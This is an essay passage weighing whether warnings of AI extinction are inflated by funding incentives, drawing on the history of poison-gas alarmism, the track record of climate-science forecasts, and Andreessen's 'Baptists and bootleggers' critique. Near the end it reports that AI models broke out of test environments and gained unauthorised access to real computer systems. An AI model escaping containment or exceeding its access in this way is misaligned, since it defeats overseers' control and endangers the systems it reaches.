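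| Impact if they happened | Second, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact if they happened | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only one of the seven changes is a decrease. It narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and it did not recur in the larger third experiment. The headlines may even have made people slightly more worried about AI in general.

These are the opinions of individuals, however, and critics mostly complain about institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that the experiments count against distraction in individuals, but points out that they leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reply that critics have not shown that talk of extinction caused the boom in AI investment or that the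 boom drew effort away from present harms. ChatGPT could explain both the investment and the worry. (Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, one of the organisations under attack.)

The record from 2023, when warnings of extinction from AI first made headlines, mostly supports the defenders. President Biden's executive order on AI that October, since revoked, covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. Google searches for "algorithmic bias" and "AI ethics" rose after the spring's warnings. In 2021, the Ford Foundation gave $570,000 over five years to the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. It added $1.33 million over three years in August 2023. That November, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms.

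The clearest evidence on the other side comes from Britain's AI Safety Summit, also in November 2023, where three of the four round tables on risk dealt with catastrophic dangers. The organisers argued that existing bodies could handle the other risks. None of this evidence shows what would have happened without the warnings, and searches and grants might have grown even faster. The evidence also predates the large increase in AI safety funding in 2025 and 2026.

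Ford's grants are a weak test of competition for money because Ford was not choosing between funding work on bias and work on extinction. Donors and advisers who rank causes do choose between causes. In 2025, 80,000 Hours turned away from other causes to concentrate on AI, and every dollar Good Ventures spends on AI is one it can't spend on malaria. In these cases, the critics are right that AI draws resources from other causes. But a priority ranking is meant to do this, and whether it does harm depends on whether the ranking is correct.

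## How have people working on chemical weapons described their cause?

A century ago, people made forecasts about poison gas about as frightening as today's forecasts about superintelligence. Some of these people had budgets and profits at stake. Historians have since compared the poison gas forecasts with what happened, which nobody can yet do for superintelligence.

### Gas in the First World War

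In April 1915, German troops near Ypres, Belgium, released chlorine from thousands of cylinders, and the wind carried it into the Allied trenches. Both sides used gas for the rest of the war, about 113,000 tons of it, according to a 1971 history of chemical weapons by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

Gas caused a small share of soldiers' deaths. The British force in France recorded 185,706 gas casualties and 5,899 gas deaths, or about 1% of its battle deaths. About 3% of its gas casualties died, compared with more than a quarter of all its battle casualties. The records leave out men who died before reaching a medical unit, so gas killed somewhat more than they show. One rough estimate for all armies is just over 91,000 gas deaths, about 1% of the roughly nine million soldiers who died. More than half of those gas deaths were Russian. Scientists for Global Responsibility's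 *The legacy of chemical weapons, a century on from the ban* puts gas's share at "up to 3%" of all fatalities, possibly by confusing that share with the death rate among gassed soldiers.

Gas was much better than high explosive at injuring people. On average, a ton of gas caused about 12 casualties, a ton of high explosive caused five, and a ton of mustard gas or a similar blistering agent caused 36. These figures come from an officer in the American gas service, who had some interest in making gas look effective, but they suggest that its supporters had a reasonable argument.

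In 1919 people might think gas humane, terrifying or about as horrible as any other weapon, depending on what they had read or which veterans they knew. The Trench, a blog on disarmament, says that for soldiers at the front it had become one nuisance among others.

### A service and an industry in need of help

The US Army set up its Chemical Warfare Service in mid-1918. It employed about 20,000 people when the war ended and was down to 800 men within six months. The Secretary of War and the Army's Chief of Staff recommended abolishing it.

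Amos Fries, a brigadier general who had organised American gas troops in France, lobbied Congress to keep the Chemical Warfare Service. He hired professional publicists and won the support of veterans' groups and the American Chemical Society. *U.S. Chemical Warfare Service*, an online exhibit, describes speeches and articles in which he sensationalised the danger of disbanding the service. The chemical industry's main technical journal published an eleven-page editorial, which declared that "gas will determine peace or decide victory in future war" and listed the members of the relevant congressional committees. Congress made the service permanent in June 1920. *The Future of Chemical Warfare* (Fries and West, 1921) continued to make the case for peacetime research.

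American and British chemical companies wanted tariffs or import bans to keep out German firms, which had held close to a world monopoly in dyes before the First World War. While lobbying over the Treaty of Versailles, the American companies had learned that the public responded to the danger of gas more than to any other argument, and they campaigned on it from 1919 to 1925. In Britain, The Times ran three long articles in a single month with headlines such as "Dyes the Key of War". The first was by a dye manufacturer who had made mustard gas during the war.

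The companies' central argument, that a dye factory could switch to making gas quite quickly, was true. Some of the people who helped them were sincere, too. SIPRI believes that Victor Lefebure, a chemical executive and wartime gas expert, wrote the other two articles in The Times. Lefebure was also an ardent supporter of disarmament and was truly alarmed by the dangers of gas.

The claims about lewisite, then a new American poison, are harder to defend. The Chemical Warfare Service announced that three drops on the skin would kill anybody. Publicists added that, with a favourable wind, a dozen large lewisite bombs might have wiped out the population of Berlin.

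The service had put lewisite into production in 1918 without a field trial, and did not fully evaluate it until 1942. It estimated from tests on dogs that about 2.6 grams on the skin would kill a person, though later researchers thought a smaller amount would be enough. That estimate equals about 26 ordinary drops of a tenth of a gram each. For three drops to contain that much, each would have to be about a centimetre across. Lewisite was about as potent as mustard gas. As for bombing Berlin, the service had designed "a crude bomb or two" and tested a clumsy aircraft spray tank without much success.

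Historians largely agree that the campaigners exaggerated. The political scientists Price and Tannenwald, in *Norms and Deterrence*, quote an earlier verdict that the claims about new weapons were "totally irresponsible", and conclude that the public image of gas was far out of proportion to the danger at the time. If anything, gas had become less effective since 1918 because gas masks had improved. Literary Digest's *'Viper' Weapons* was already sceptical of Fries's campaign in 1921.

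### How the warnings led to a ban

Fries wanted Americans to fear gas enough to pay for more of it. Many of them decided that nobody should have it.

At a disarmament conference in Washington in 1921 and 1922, a subcommittee of experts recommended treating gas like high explosives, with a ban on using it against cities but not against armies. The American delegation rejected this advice and pushed through a complete ban on using gas in war. Its own advisers had written in terms that would not look out of place on an AI campaigner's website. A US Navy committee warned that gas might become so efficient as to "endanger the very existence of civilization". A national survey found 366,975 people in favour of abolition and 19 in favour of the experts' compromise. (No random sample gives a result like that, so it was probably closer to a petition.)

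The Washington treaty never took effect because France objected to its rules on submarines, but diplomats reused its wording in the Geneva Protocol of June 1925. Countries that joined the protocol agreed not to use chemical or bacteriological weapons in war, though they could still make and store them. The protocol described the use of these weapons as "justly condemned by the general opinion of the civilized world".

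Richard Price has studied how gas became taboo, meaning that governments came to see its use as illegitimate even where it might help them win. Price and Tannenwald argue that the taboo owes a lot to luck. They reject the common assumption that gas is simply too cruel to use, because armies accept other weapons that are just as cruel. In 1899 governments had agreed at The Hague not to fire shells filled with asphyxiating gas, largely because no such shells existed and they seemed to be giving up nothing. Delegates in the 1920s could then present a ban as repeating an old rule, which was much easier than making a new one. The other piece of luck was the campaign by Fries and the chemical companies, without which, Price and Tannenwald suggest, a ban might not have been on the international agenda at all.

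That last claim may be too strong. The campaign probably made a ban more popular and brought it sooner, but the idea did not depend on Fries. Many officers already despised gas as a breach of their professional code. In early 1918, before the Chemical Warfare Service existed, the International Committee of the Red Cross appealed to governments to give gas up, predicting a struggle that would "surpass in ferocity and brutality anything yet known to history".

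Once the ban threatened the service, its supporters changed their emphasis. When the US Senate considered the Geneva Protocol in 1926, they told senators that gas was more humane than bullets and shells, citing a questionnaire sent to 3,500 doctors. Members of the service published much milder assessments of what gas could do. The president of the American Chemical Society blamed the public's dislike of gas on hysteria and propaganda, although the society had helped to spread both. The New York Review of Books attributes the protocol's defeat to a "gas lobby" of officers, chemists, companies and veterans. The government withdrew the protocol before a vote, and the United States did not ratify it until 1975.

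Supporters of gas had called it humane before, so the change was partly a return to an earlier claim. It is still the best evidence that self-interest shaped what they said, because the threat to their service explains it and nothing they had learned about gas between 1921 and 1926 does.

Their alarm helped save the service in 1920, but after the Washington conference the War Department limited gas research to defence and cut the service's funding to a bare minimum. The American companies did better, since Congress gave them high tariffs on dyes in 1922.

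### The gassed cities that never came

By the early 1930s, the most frightening claims about chemical weapons came from people who wanted to abolish war. British pacifists and public figures often repeated the claim that 40 tons of a new gas would kill everyone in London.

SIPRI traced that number to a 1928 lecture to a military audience. The speaker said that a London fog contains about a pound of solid particles per million cubic yards of air, and estimated, with many qualifications, that a quarter of a ton of chemical per square mile might produce a similar concentration. At that rate, 40 tons would cover 160 square miles. But the chemicals were irritants that would rarely have killed anyone at that concentration. In a speech to Parliament five months later, a former munitions minister turned the calculation into a forecast of mass death, and others quoted him.

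The British government exploited the fear of gas as well. It expected high explosives to do most of the damage in an air raid, but its first booklet on air raid precautions, in 1935, dealt only with gas. Officials seem to have reasoned that gas would hold people's attention long enough for them to learn about the other dangers, and that people would be less likely to panic if they knew how to protect themselves from it. They later arranged lectures to correct the wilder estimates. By May 1939 Britain had enough gas masks for everyone except very small children.

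During the Second World War, nobody dropped gas on London, and the main powers in Europe did not use it against one another's armies. By the end of the war, though, they had stockpiled far more than all sides had used in the First. Gas was used on people who had no protection against it. Italy had sprayed mustard gas on Ethiopians in 1935 and 1936, Japan used gas in China, and Germany murdered people with it in concentration camps.

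The forecasters had predicted both what gas could do to a city and whether anyone would use it, and they clearly exaggerated what it could do. British research before the war suggested that a lewisite bomb was about as likely to kill someone as an explosive bomb of the same size, and gas could not destroy a factory. But SIPRI also thinks that a determined German gas attack would have caused a great many casualties in Britain, even if people wore gas masks.

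The second claim is harder to judge because the warnings may have helped prevent the gas attacks they predicted. Fear of gas contributed to the ban and to the distribution of masks, and both made an attack less attractive. Governments also feared retaliation. In 1943 British planners decided against adding gas to the bombing of Germany because it would not have been decisive, whereas German gas on the Normandy beaches would have been.

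Price and Tannenwald argue that fear of retaliation can't fully explain why governments held back from using gas in the Second World War, since they firebombed cities even though the enemy could also hit back. They point out that the United States never used gas on Japanese soldiers in the caves of the Pacific islands, even though Japan was in no position to retaliate. This example is weaker than it seems, because American commanders did not know how badly prepared Japan was, and as late as July 1945 they believed it could start a large gas war. Until Germany surrendered, the British also worried that American use of gas in the Pacific would lead Germany to use gas on England. However, the taboo against gas had discouraged armies from training and planning for it in peacetime, so few generals were interested in using it when war came.

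Fear of gas nearly led to its use in October 1943. After a British raid on Kassel killed more than 5,000 people, German officials saw the strange colours of the bodies, suspected poison gas and began preparing to retaliate. Doctors then established that the victims had died of carbon monoxide from the fires.

### A treaty with inspectors

*The Geneva Protocol at 90, Part 1* (The Trench, 2015) explains that the Geneva Protocol laid the foundations for a much stronger agreement, the Chemical Weapons Convention. The convention opened for signature in 1993 and took effect in 1997. Countries that join it may not make, own, transfer or use chemical weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, sends inspectors to check compliance and has 193 member states.

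The OPCW's language is far calmer than Fries's. In the convention's preamble, governments say they are determined "to exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons". The OPCW describes its goal as a world "free of chemical weapons and of the threat of their use". Its governing bodies condemn any use of the weapons, by anyone, as unacceptable and contrary to international law. These statements don't rank chemical weapons above nuclear war, disease or poverty, or depend on how many people the weapons might kill.

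The closest thing to a ranking is the preamble's phrase "weapons of mass destruction", which puts chemical weapons in the same class as nuclear ones. The Cato Institute, an American libertarian think tank, objects that a single chemical weapon, unlike a single nuclear one, cannot cause massive destruction. The Center for AI Safety's 22-word statement is open to a similar objection, because it too makes its cause seem more serious by placing it next to nuclear war.

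The taboo can also give chemical weapons priority even when no one argues that they deserve it. Price (2013), in *The World's Red Line*, observes that a gas attack in Syria that August moved foreign governments to act when more than 100,000 earlier casualties had not. By the US government's count, the attack killed 1,429 people, so gas had again caused roughly 1% of the deaths, yet it received most of the attention.

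The OPCW has little reason to sound alarmed. Its members have already accepted that the weapons are illegal, so it doesn't have to persuade them. They agree on the budget together and pay dues based on the United Nations' scale, which reflects each country's ability to pay, so a frightening press release would not change any country's share. The OPCW does ask for voluntary contributions for special projects, such as destroying Syria's stockpile, and could gain from sounding urgent about those. But most of its staff may serve for no more than seven years, which limits their personal stake in keeping the organisation large.

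The OPCW also has a measurable task. In July 2023 it announced that its members had destroyed every chemical weapon they had declared, about 72,000 tonnes. Few organisations ever report that so much of their problem is gone. The OPCW stayed open and now emphasises preventing the weapons from coming back. That is a reasonable aim after the attacks in Syria, but it has no obvious end.

### What carries over to AI

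Groups such as ControlAI and MIRI are still trying to get a treaty. Their position is more like that of the Red Cross in 1918 and the pacifists of the 1930s, who used language at least as strong. It would be unfair to expect the AI groups to be as restrained as the OPCW, which already has its treaty.

The Chemical Warfare Service is also a poor match for AI campaigners. Fries warned about gas to get more money for gas, whereas most AI campaigners want governments to restrict the technology they warn about. The history does support a general suspicion of alarming claims by people who benefit from them. But the pacifists who repeated the 40-ton figure had no gas budget to protect, so a campaign can exaggerate just as badly without a financial motive.

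The reversal of 1926 is a useful test of motives because the service's interests had changed while the evidence about gas stayed the same. This test doesn't work for an AI group that has always been alarmed and has always needed grants.

Critics of AI warnings can also draw too much from the story of lewisite. SIPRI judges that popular estimates of chemical weapons in the 1920s were "a good forty years too advanced". But in the 1930s German chemists discovered nerve agents, which are far deadlier than anything Fries had. Someone who called the claims about lewisite nonsense in 1925 was right, but would have been wrong to conclude that chemists would never produce anything much worse. Most claims about extinction from AI concern systems that nobody has built yet, so pointing out the limits of current systems answers only part of the argument.

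Anyone who doubted Fries could look up casualty figures from a war in which gas had injured more than a million people, or test the poison on animals. No such record exists for superintelligence, so it is harder to show that a claim about it is exaggerated or complacent.

Exaggerating the danger of gas may even have kept its opponents from getting a better treaty. In the late 1920s several governments proposed similar plans to strengthen the Geneva Protocol with disarmament and inspections, and SIPRI thinks they might have agreed if they had negotiated about gas separately. But delegates to the World Disarmament Conference of 1932 assumed that gas could devastate cities, so they wanted near-perfect safeguards against cheating. Nobody could design these, and the conference failed for other reasons before the delegates had resolved this. Campaigners for a ban on superintelligence have a harder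 version of this problem, because governments may see little value in inspections that catch nine cheats out of ten if one secret project could kill everyone.

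## How does the language compare with that used about climate change?

World leaders have made stronger claims about the importance of climate change than the Center for AI Safety's 22-word statement makes about AI, though they rarely predict extinction. Climate scientists have also been accused of exaggerating to win grants, as AI organisations are now. In the climate scientists' case, people can check the accusation against decades of measurements.

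### Rival claims to first place

In the summer of 2013 Barack Obama called climate change "the global threat of our time", a phrase that 80,000 Hours quotes to disagree with it. António Guterres, the United Nations Secretary-General, called climate change "the defining issue of our time" in September 2018. In October 2021 the World Health Organization (WHO) described it as "the single biggest health threat facing humanity". The table lists these claims alongside some made about AI.

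| Who made the claim | Claim | Does it rank the problem first? | Does it predict extinction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obama, 2013 | Climate is "the global threat of our time" | Yes | No |
| Guterres, 2018 | Climate is "the defining issue of our time" | Yes | No |
| WHO, 2021 | Climate is "the single biggest health threat" | Among health threats | No |
| Center for AI Safety, 2023 | Extinction from AI should be "a global priority" | No | Only as a risk |
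| Miller of PauseAI UK, 2026 | AI is "the most important issue of our age" | Yes | No |
| MIRI | Extinction is the "default consequence" of superintelligence | No | Yes, if someone builds it |

Miller and Guterres used nearly the same words about different problems. Obama did not need climate grants, so people clearly make claims this strong without that incentive. (They may have others. Presidents want votes, and the WHO relies heavily on voluntary contributions.)

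None of the officials made a forecast like MIRI's. Extinction Rebellion named itself after the outcome it wants to prevent, but the name doesn't indicate how likely that outcome is. Much of the public has gone further than the officials. According to 80,000 Hours' *Climate change*, over half of young people worry that climate change has doomed humanity, while most scientists think it is nearly impossible for warming to cause extinction directly.

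### Why 80,000 Hours ranks climate change lower

80,000 Hours agrees that climate change will be "hugely destructive" and that the poorest people will suffer most. It relies for its science on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the body through which governments and scientists assess climate research. It disagrees with Obama about whether warming could end civilisation.

To find out, it considers a deliberately extreme case in which people burn all the fossil fuel they could ever recover. This would create a one-in-six chance of more than 9°C of warming by 2100. A disputed study suggests that clouds shading the oceans might then break up, which could bring total warming to about 13°C. Working outdoors in the tropics would be impossible for most of the year, and one expert whom 80,000 Hours consulted expected hundreds of millions of deaths from drought and failed harvests.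 But people could still live and grow food on a large part of the Earth. Even if the polar ice caps melted completely, raising the sea by 80 metres, most land would stay above water.

80,000 Hours guesses that the chance of warming directly causing extinction is less than one in a million. It puts the indirect risk, mainly from wars that warming makes more likely, at about one in 10,000. Hilton's 10% for AI, which includes catastrophes short of extinction, is 1,000 times that indirect risk, and the superforecasters' 0.38% is 38 times it. So a reader can think 80,000 Hours greatly overestimates the risk from AI and still agree that AI threatens humanity's survival more than climate change does.

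80,000 Hours' economic argument is weaker. In the most pessimistic analyses it mentions, warming cuts the world's output by 30%. If the economy grows by 2.5% a year for 75 years, people will be about six times richer than today without that cut, and 4.2 times richer with it. This is reassuring only if growth continues at the usual rate on a much hotter planet, which is part of what pessimists doubt. People near the equator could also starve while average income rises. In 80,000 Hours' own illustration, maize yields there fall by about 24% with 5°C of warming.

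Climate change also gets far more money. 80,000 Hours estimates climate philanthropy at $6 billion to $10 billion a year and all climate finance at about $1.6 trillion. Coefficient Giving's planned $1 billion for AI would by itself narrow the gap in philanthropy to a factor of six to ten. The gap in total finance is still enormous, but the $1.6 trillion includes commercial investment in projects such as solar farms, and such investment is not comparable with grants.

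Obama and 80,000 Hours could both be right. Obama was talking about what society as a whole should worry about, while 80,000 Hours advises individuals "given how the rest of society spends its resources" (*Updates to our problem rankings of factory farming, climate change, and more*, 2024).

Some effective altruists think this ranking undervalues climate change. *Does climate change deserve more attention within EA*, a 2019 forum post, accepts that warming probably isn't an existential risk by itself, but argues that it could multiply other risks. *Updated Climate Change Problem Profile* (2019) reviews 80,000 Hours' 2016 assessment and raises the neglectedness score from 2 to 4, for a total of 24 points. Wiblin's 2017 scores for AI add up to 27, but AI has since lost about four points for neglectedness, which would put climate change slightly ahead. However, the climate change total is one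 critic's estimate, and AI may now deserve more points for scale or solvability than it did in 2017.

Researchers have also objected that too few people study the worst cases. In 2022 a group led by Luke Kemp, of the University of Cambridge, called the possibility that climate change could cause societal collapse or extinction "dangerously underexplored". 80,000 Hours partly agrees, saying that little research deals with how climate change interacts with other catastrophic risks, and that research on the methane frozen beneath the sea floor seems underdeveloped.

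The estimate of indirect risk has also changed a lot. A reader commenting on *Climate change problem profile* quoted an earlier version that put it at about one in 1,000, ten times the present figure. If that were right, the superforecasters' estimate for AI would be less than four times the climate estimate. Hilton defended the lower figure by arguing that many rare things would have to happen together for climate change to end humanity. This is a good reason for a low estimate, but sceptics can make the same argument about AI, since most accounts of an AI takeover also have many steps.

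### The charge that scientists exaggerate for money

Critics of climate science have long said that researchers overstate the danger to attract publicity and grants. *Climate change prediction* (Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, 2013) cites the climatologist Patrick Michaels as one source of the charge. Some climate sceptics now suspect AI campaigners too. The sceptic website Watts Up With That published *I Was Offered Money to Tell You AI Will Kill Us* (Worrall, September 2026), whose title comes from the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder.

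Brysse and colleagues tested the charge by comparing the IPCC's past predictions with later measurements. In 2001 the IPCC projected that the sea would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year, but between 1993 and 2006 it rose by 3.3 millimetres a year. Summer sea ice in the Arctic shrank much faster than the models had predicted, and none of the IPCC's projections included greenhouse gases escaping from thawing permafrost. Temperatures were mostly in line with its projections. The clearest overestimates came from its first report, in 1990.

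Brysse and colleagues concluded that climate scientists tend to understate their findings, a habit they named "erring on the side of least drama". They think scientists demand more evidence for alarming results than for undramatic ones because they value restraint so highly. When the IPCC prepared its 2007 report, it could not reliably model how quickly the polar ice sheets might slide into the sea, so it left out any future acceleration and projected a sea level rise of 0.18 to 0.59 metres by 2100. Soon afterwards, individual scientists published estimates as high as two metres.

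Scientists can also face criticism for a false alarm. In February 1992 NASA warned that a hole in the ozone layer might open over the Arctic that spring. The late winter was warmer than expected, and no hole appeared. The Washington Times accused NASA of crying wolf, and a NASA spokesman promised no further press release "until we have a complete story to tell". An Arctic hole comparable to some of those over the Antarctic did open in 2011.

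In *Science is the Shortcut* (2013), a blog post, the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. was unconvinced by the claim of a general bias toward predictions that are too low. He counted only 11 predictions behind the claim, of which five were accurate, five were too low and one was too high. If scientists were equally likely to miss in either direction, at least five of six misses would still be too low about 11% of the time. The cases also overlap, since three of the 11 are about sea level. Pielke pointed out that the IPCC's 2007 report alone contained 2,744 findings, from which anyone could choose a different set.

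So Brysse and colleagues have only modest evidence that scientists understate. But their cases are worse for anyone who thinks scientists exaggerate for money, because that theory predicts misses on the high side. Pielke rejected both theories and saw no evidence of systematic bias in either direction. (Five days after writing the post, Pielke added, came a request to leave the editorial board of the journal that had published Brysse and colleagues.)

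Critics have often quoted the climatologist Stephen Schneider as saying that scientists "have to offer up scary scenarios". In the full passage, which Brysse and colleagues reprint, Schneider describes a conflict between being effective and being honest, and hopes for "being both". The full passage is much less damning, but in it Schneider does admit that wanting media coverage pushes scientists towards drama. Brysse and colleagues reply that such drama has not entered the scientific literature, though their evidence does not cover interviews or speeches.

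The argument that funding biases researchers is awkward to apply to Brysse and the three co-authors. The oil company BP helped pay for Brysse's work through a programme at Princeton, and the National Science Foundation, a US government agency, supported all four authors. A suspicious reader could blame either funder for the conclusion, but the source of the money did not affect how much the sea rose. RealClimate's *Science is not value free* (2024) similarly objects to dismissing scientists for their values, because all scientists have values and the argument could discredit anything they recommend.

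### The glaciers that were supposed to vanish by 2035

The best-known error in an IPCC report overstated the effects of climate change. In 2007 the IPCC's volume on the impacts of warming described the chance of the Himalayan glaciers disappearing by 2035 as "very high" if the Earth kept warming at its current rate. The IPCC had taken this claim from a report by the conservation group WWF that had not been peer reviewed.

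In January 2010 the IPCC (2010) expressed regret for the "poor application" of its procedures but maintained that its broader conclusion about shrinking glaciers was sound. Two months later the UN and the IPCC asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, to review how the IPCC worked.

The IPCC had kept every reviewer's comment and every reply, so the InterAcademy Council could trace the mistake. According to its *Climate change assessments* (2010), the draft predicted in one sentence that the glaciers would probably disappear by 2035, and in the next that they would shrink to 100,000 square kilometres by the same year. One reviewer noticed the contradiction, and the writing team's note reads, "Missed to clarify this one". Another reviewer pointed to research suggesting that some large glaciers in the western Himalaya were growing, and the team replied that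 it couldn't get hold of the papers.

The council blamed the authors for not considering the comments carefully and the editors for not making them do so. Drafts of the 2007 report had received 90,000 comments, and the authors were volunteers on a tight schedule. Carelessness is enough to explain the error, though the council was examining procedures and did not investigate anyone's motives.

It also found, more generally, that in the impacts volume some authors had expressed "high confidence" in statements that had little evidence behind them or were too vague to refute. *Assessing an IPCC assessment* (2010), a review by the Dutch government's environmental assessment agency, PBL, found no errors that undermined the main conclusions on regional impacts, but noted that the summaries tended to single out negative effects, an approach governments had agreed to. Robert Watson, a former IPCC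 chair whom Pielke quotes, found it worrying that the mistakes all seemed to overstate the impact.

These findings are compatible with those of Brysse and colleagues, who mostly studied the IPCC's volumes on physical science. The same organisation can be cautious about how fast the sea will rise and too gloomy about what warming will do to people. AI organisations could have a similar mixture of biases, so a careful technical paper is weak evidence that the campaign page citing it is also careful.

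According to Scientific American, the council's review was at least the sixth of the IPCC in a year. Although the UN's environment programme, one of the IPCC's two parent bodies, commissioned it for $950,000, the review criticised the IPCC's management and its handling of uncertainty.

### Past forecasts and measured warming

Climate models have the longest record to check. *Evaluating the performance of past climate model projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) compared 17 projections published between 1970 and 2007 with the warming that followed. According to Skeptical Science, ten were consistent with the measurements, four were too warm and three too cool. If modellers had inflated their forecasts to win grants, many more of the misses should have been too warm.

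Some projections missed because the modellers guessed wrongly how much greenhouse gas people would emit, which depends on politics and economics. Hausfather and colleagues therefore also calculated how much warming each model produced for a given change in the Earth's energy balance, and found that 14 of the 17 were consistent with the measurements. This adjustment is reasonable for judging a model's physics, but governments had to plan with the original forecasts, so the unadjusted score of ten is more relevant to them.

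One member of the team, Gavin Schmidt, develops climate models at NASA and so had an interest in the result. But the data and code are public (RealClimate, 2019), so anyone who suspects the team of favouring the models can repeat the calculation. According to the same blog, the accuracy of the best early forecast, from 1972, was partly due to luck.

Sceptics have used the same kind of test. *Assessing the consistency between short-term global temperature trends in observations and climate model projections* (Michaels, Knappenberger and colleagues, 2013) compared measured trends with 51 runs of 20 climate models. Pielke pointed out in the same year that temperatures were near the bottom of the range in the newest models. People who distrusted one another's motives could therefore argue about how well the models matched measured temperatures.

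Modellers still use such checks. *ClimateBench v2.0* (2026), a set of tests for climate models, scores them partly on whether they reproduce past warming. It also checks whether they respond correctly to the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines, which briefly disturbed the world's climate.

### What AI has instead

The accusation that climate scientists exaggerated to win grants could be tested mainly because they had predicted a quantity that other people measured. AI systems are measured too, but mostly on what they can do. On one set of doctoral-level science questions that 80,000 Hours cites, AI models' scores range from 13% to 93%, while human experts average about 70%. Such results can be used to check whether somebody exaggerated the pace of progress, but not whether a more capable system would escape human control or whether extinction would follow.

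Temperature records are also limited as evidence. They support the climate models, but not Obama's claim that climate change is the global threat of our time, or 80,000 Hours' guess that the chance of climate change directly causing human extinction is below one in a million. It would be fairer to compare estimates of extinction risk from AI with claims like these than with temperature forecasts.

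Climate scientists also have a wider range of funders than AI safety researchers. When the InterAcademy Council reported, 194 governments took part in the IPCC, including large oil exporters with good reason to object to exaggeration. The governments approve its summaries for policymakers line by line. The council worried about political interference, but suggested that the governments' different agendas might cancel each other out. Governments also fund some AI safety research, but Coefficient Giving's share of the field's philanthropy is so large that no other donor can balance it.

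AI does have a formal assessment, the International AI Safety Report. Governments commissioned it at the British summit of November 2023, and the first full edition appeared in January 2025. According to 80,000 Hours, it aims to represent the scientific consensus much as the IPCC does, and it names "society losing control of general-purpose AI" as a key concern. Countries nominate experts to advise the writers but don't approve the text line by line. That makes the report quicker to write and harder for governments to weaken, but also easier for them to ignore. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly agreed to create a separate 40-member scientific panel on AI.

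Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, also signed the 22-word statement. The InterAcademy Council warned the IPCC's leaders that "straying into advocacy" could only hurt its credibility, and by that standard Bengio's signature could hurt the report's. But excluding everyone who had publicly expressed concern about extinction would have ruled out many of the field's leading researchers.

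Neither the IPCC nor its AI counterpart, the International AI Safety Report, is responsible for checking what campaigners say, so their work is not evidence that claims by groups such as Extinction Rebellion or ControlAI are reliable. When the Future of Life Institute and PauseAI publish survey figures that are hard to reconcile, readers have no reviewers' comments to consult for an explanation.

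## What do critics say about the money, and how do the accused reply?

Nobody can check warnings of extinction from AI against anything like the temperature record used for climate change, so the debate about the money behind these warnings has mostly been about motives.

Critics make three charges, often together: that a few rich donors decide which dangers the field works on, that the people they pay exaggerate, and that the danger isn't real. Each could be true without the others. Donors might have chosen the subject and still chosen well. Poison gas was a real weapon, and Amos Fries's publicists exaggerated it anyway. A reply can therefore refute one charge and leave the other two unanswered, as most of the replies have done.

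### Baptists and bootleggers

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made all three charges in a 2023 essay on the website of his firm, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). He borrowed an idea economists use to explain why the United States banned alcohol in the 1920s. Baptists supported the ban because they thought drink ruined people's lives, and bootleggers because they made money selling illegal liquor. In Andreessen's version, the Baptists sincerely believe AI is dangerous and the bootleggers expect to profit from restrictions on it.

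He then counts many of the apparent Baptists as bootleggers. He writes that anyone who gets a salary or a grant "to foster AI panic" is probably a bootlegger, and that professional AI risk researchers are "paid to be doomers".

Andreessen's best argument is that "bootleggers", who back regulation because they profit from it, usually get their way even when the "Baptists", who sincerely believe in it, are right. After the 2008 financial crisis, reformers wanted to break up the banks that were "too big to fail", but by his account the big banks shaped the new law and ended up much larger. This is regulatory capture, where regulation serves the companies it is supposed to restrain. An honest safety group could judge the danger correctly, take no money from companies and still help pass a law that mainly protects the biggest AI developers.

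The comparison suits grant-funded groups less well. A bootlegger profits from a ban because it keeps legal competitors out. MIRI wants a worldwide halt to work on superintelligence, but a halt would give donors much less reason to fund its warnings. Financially, such a group does best when people stay worried and governments do nothing. That puts it closer to the Baptist ministers, who also drew salaries. Few people would take those salaries as proof that the ministers' opposition to alcohol was insincere.

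Andreessen's test would also apply to him, because his firm invests in AI companies and his essay argues against restricting them. Hashim and Irwin reported that the firm later helped start the super PAC Leading the Future.

He writes that impugning people's motives "isn't sufficient", and he also argues that the danger is imaginary. He says AI is mathematics and code, and is no more likely than a toaster to come alive and want to kill people. He complains that the believers offer no testable hypothesis and can't say what would prove them wrong.

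Point Nine's *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten*, a reply from another venture capital firm, objects that Andreessen "resorts to psychoanalyzing those who voice concerns". It adds that he says nothing about the issue itself except that AI is not alive. This overlooks his question about how the warnings could be tested, which is a good question and now has part of an answer. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). The models did not need to be alive to do this. If they had stayed inside every test environment even as they became more capable, that would have counted against the warnings. But gaining access to computer systems is far less serious than causing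 extinction, and Andreessen could still fairly ask what would show that the larger claim is false.

### Student clubs and congressional staff

The evidence that donors set the agenda is much better, and two news organisations gathered a lot of it in 2023.

The Washington Post reported, in an article reprinted by the Anchorage Daily News, that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) had put nearly half a billion dollars into training and recruiting people to work on the danger of rogue AI. A new fellowship paid undergraduates who led AI safety groups as much as $80,000 a year. It also covered up to $100,000 of a group's expenses and added $14,500 towards the leader's health insurance. Such groups had appeared on about 20 American and European campuses over about 18 months.

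Gabriel Mukobi, who announced Stanford's group in 2022, planned to recruit students widely and to "avoid targeted outreach to unaligned AI professors". Mukobi said the worry was the group's reputation, but the plan also meant that students would hear the case for AI risk from people who accepted it before they heard from experts who didn't. The reporter also noticed that Mukobi was more measured in conversation than in recruiting emails, which warned of "human extinction or our permanent disempowerment". That is a small piece of evidence for the charge of exaggeration, though students often oversell their clubs.

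Timnit Gebru, who used to co-lead Google's AI ethics team, told the Post that the conversation about AI was "just hijacked". Gebru and other researchers wanted attention for harms that were already happening, such as racist algorithms that help decide who gets a mortgage, and the use of artists' work in AI models without payment.

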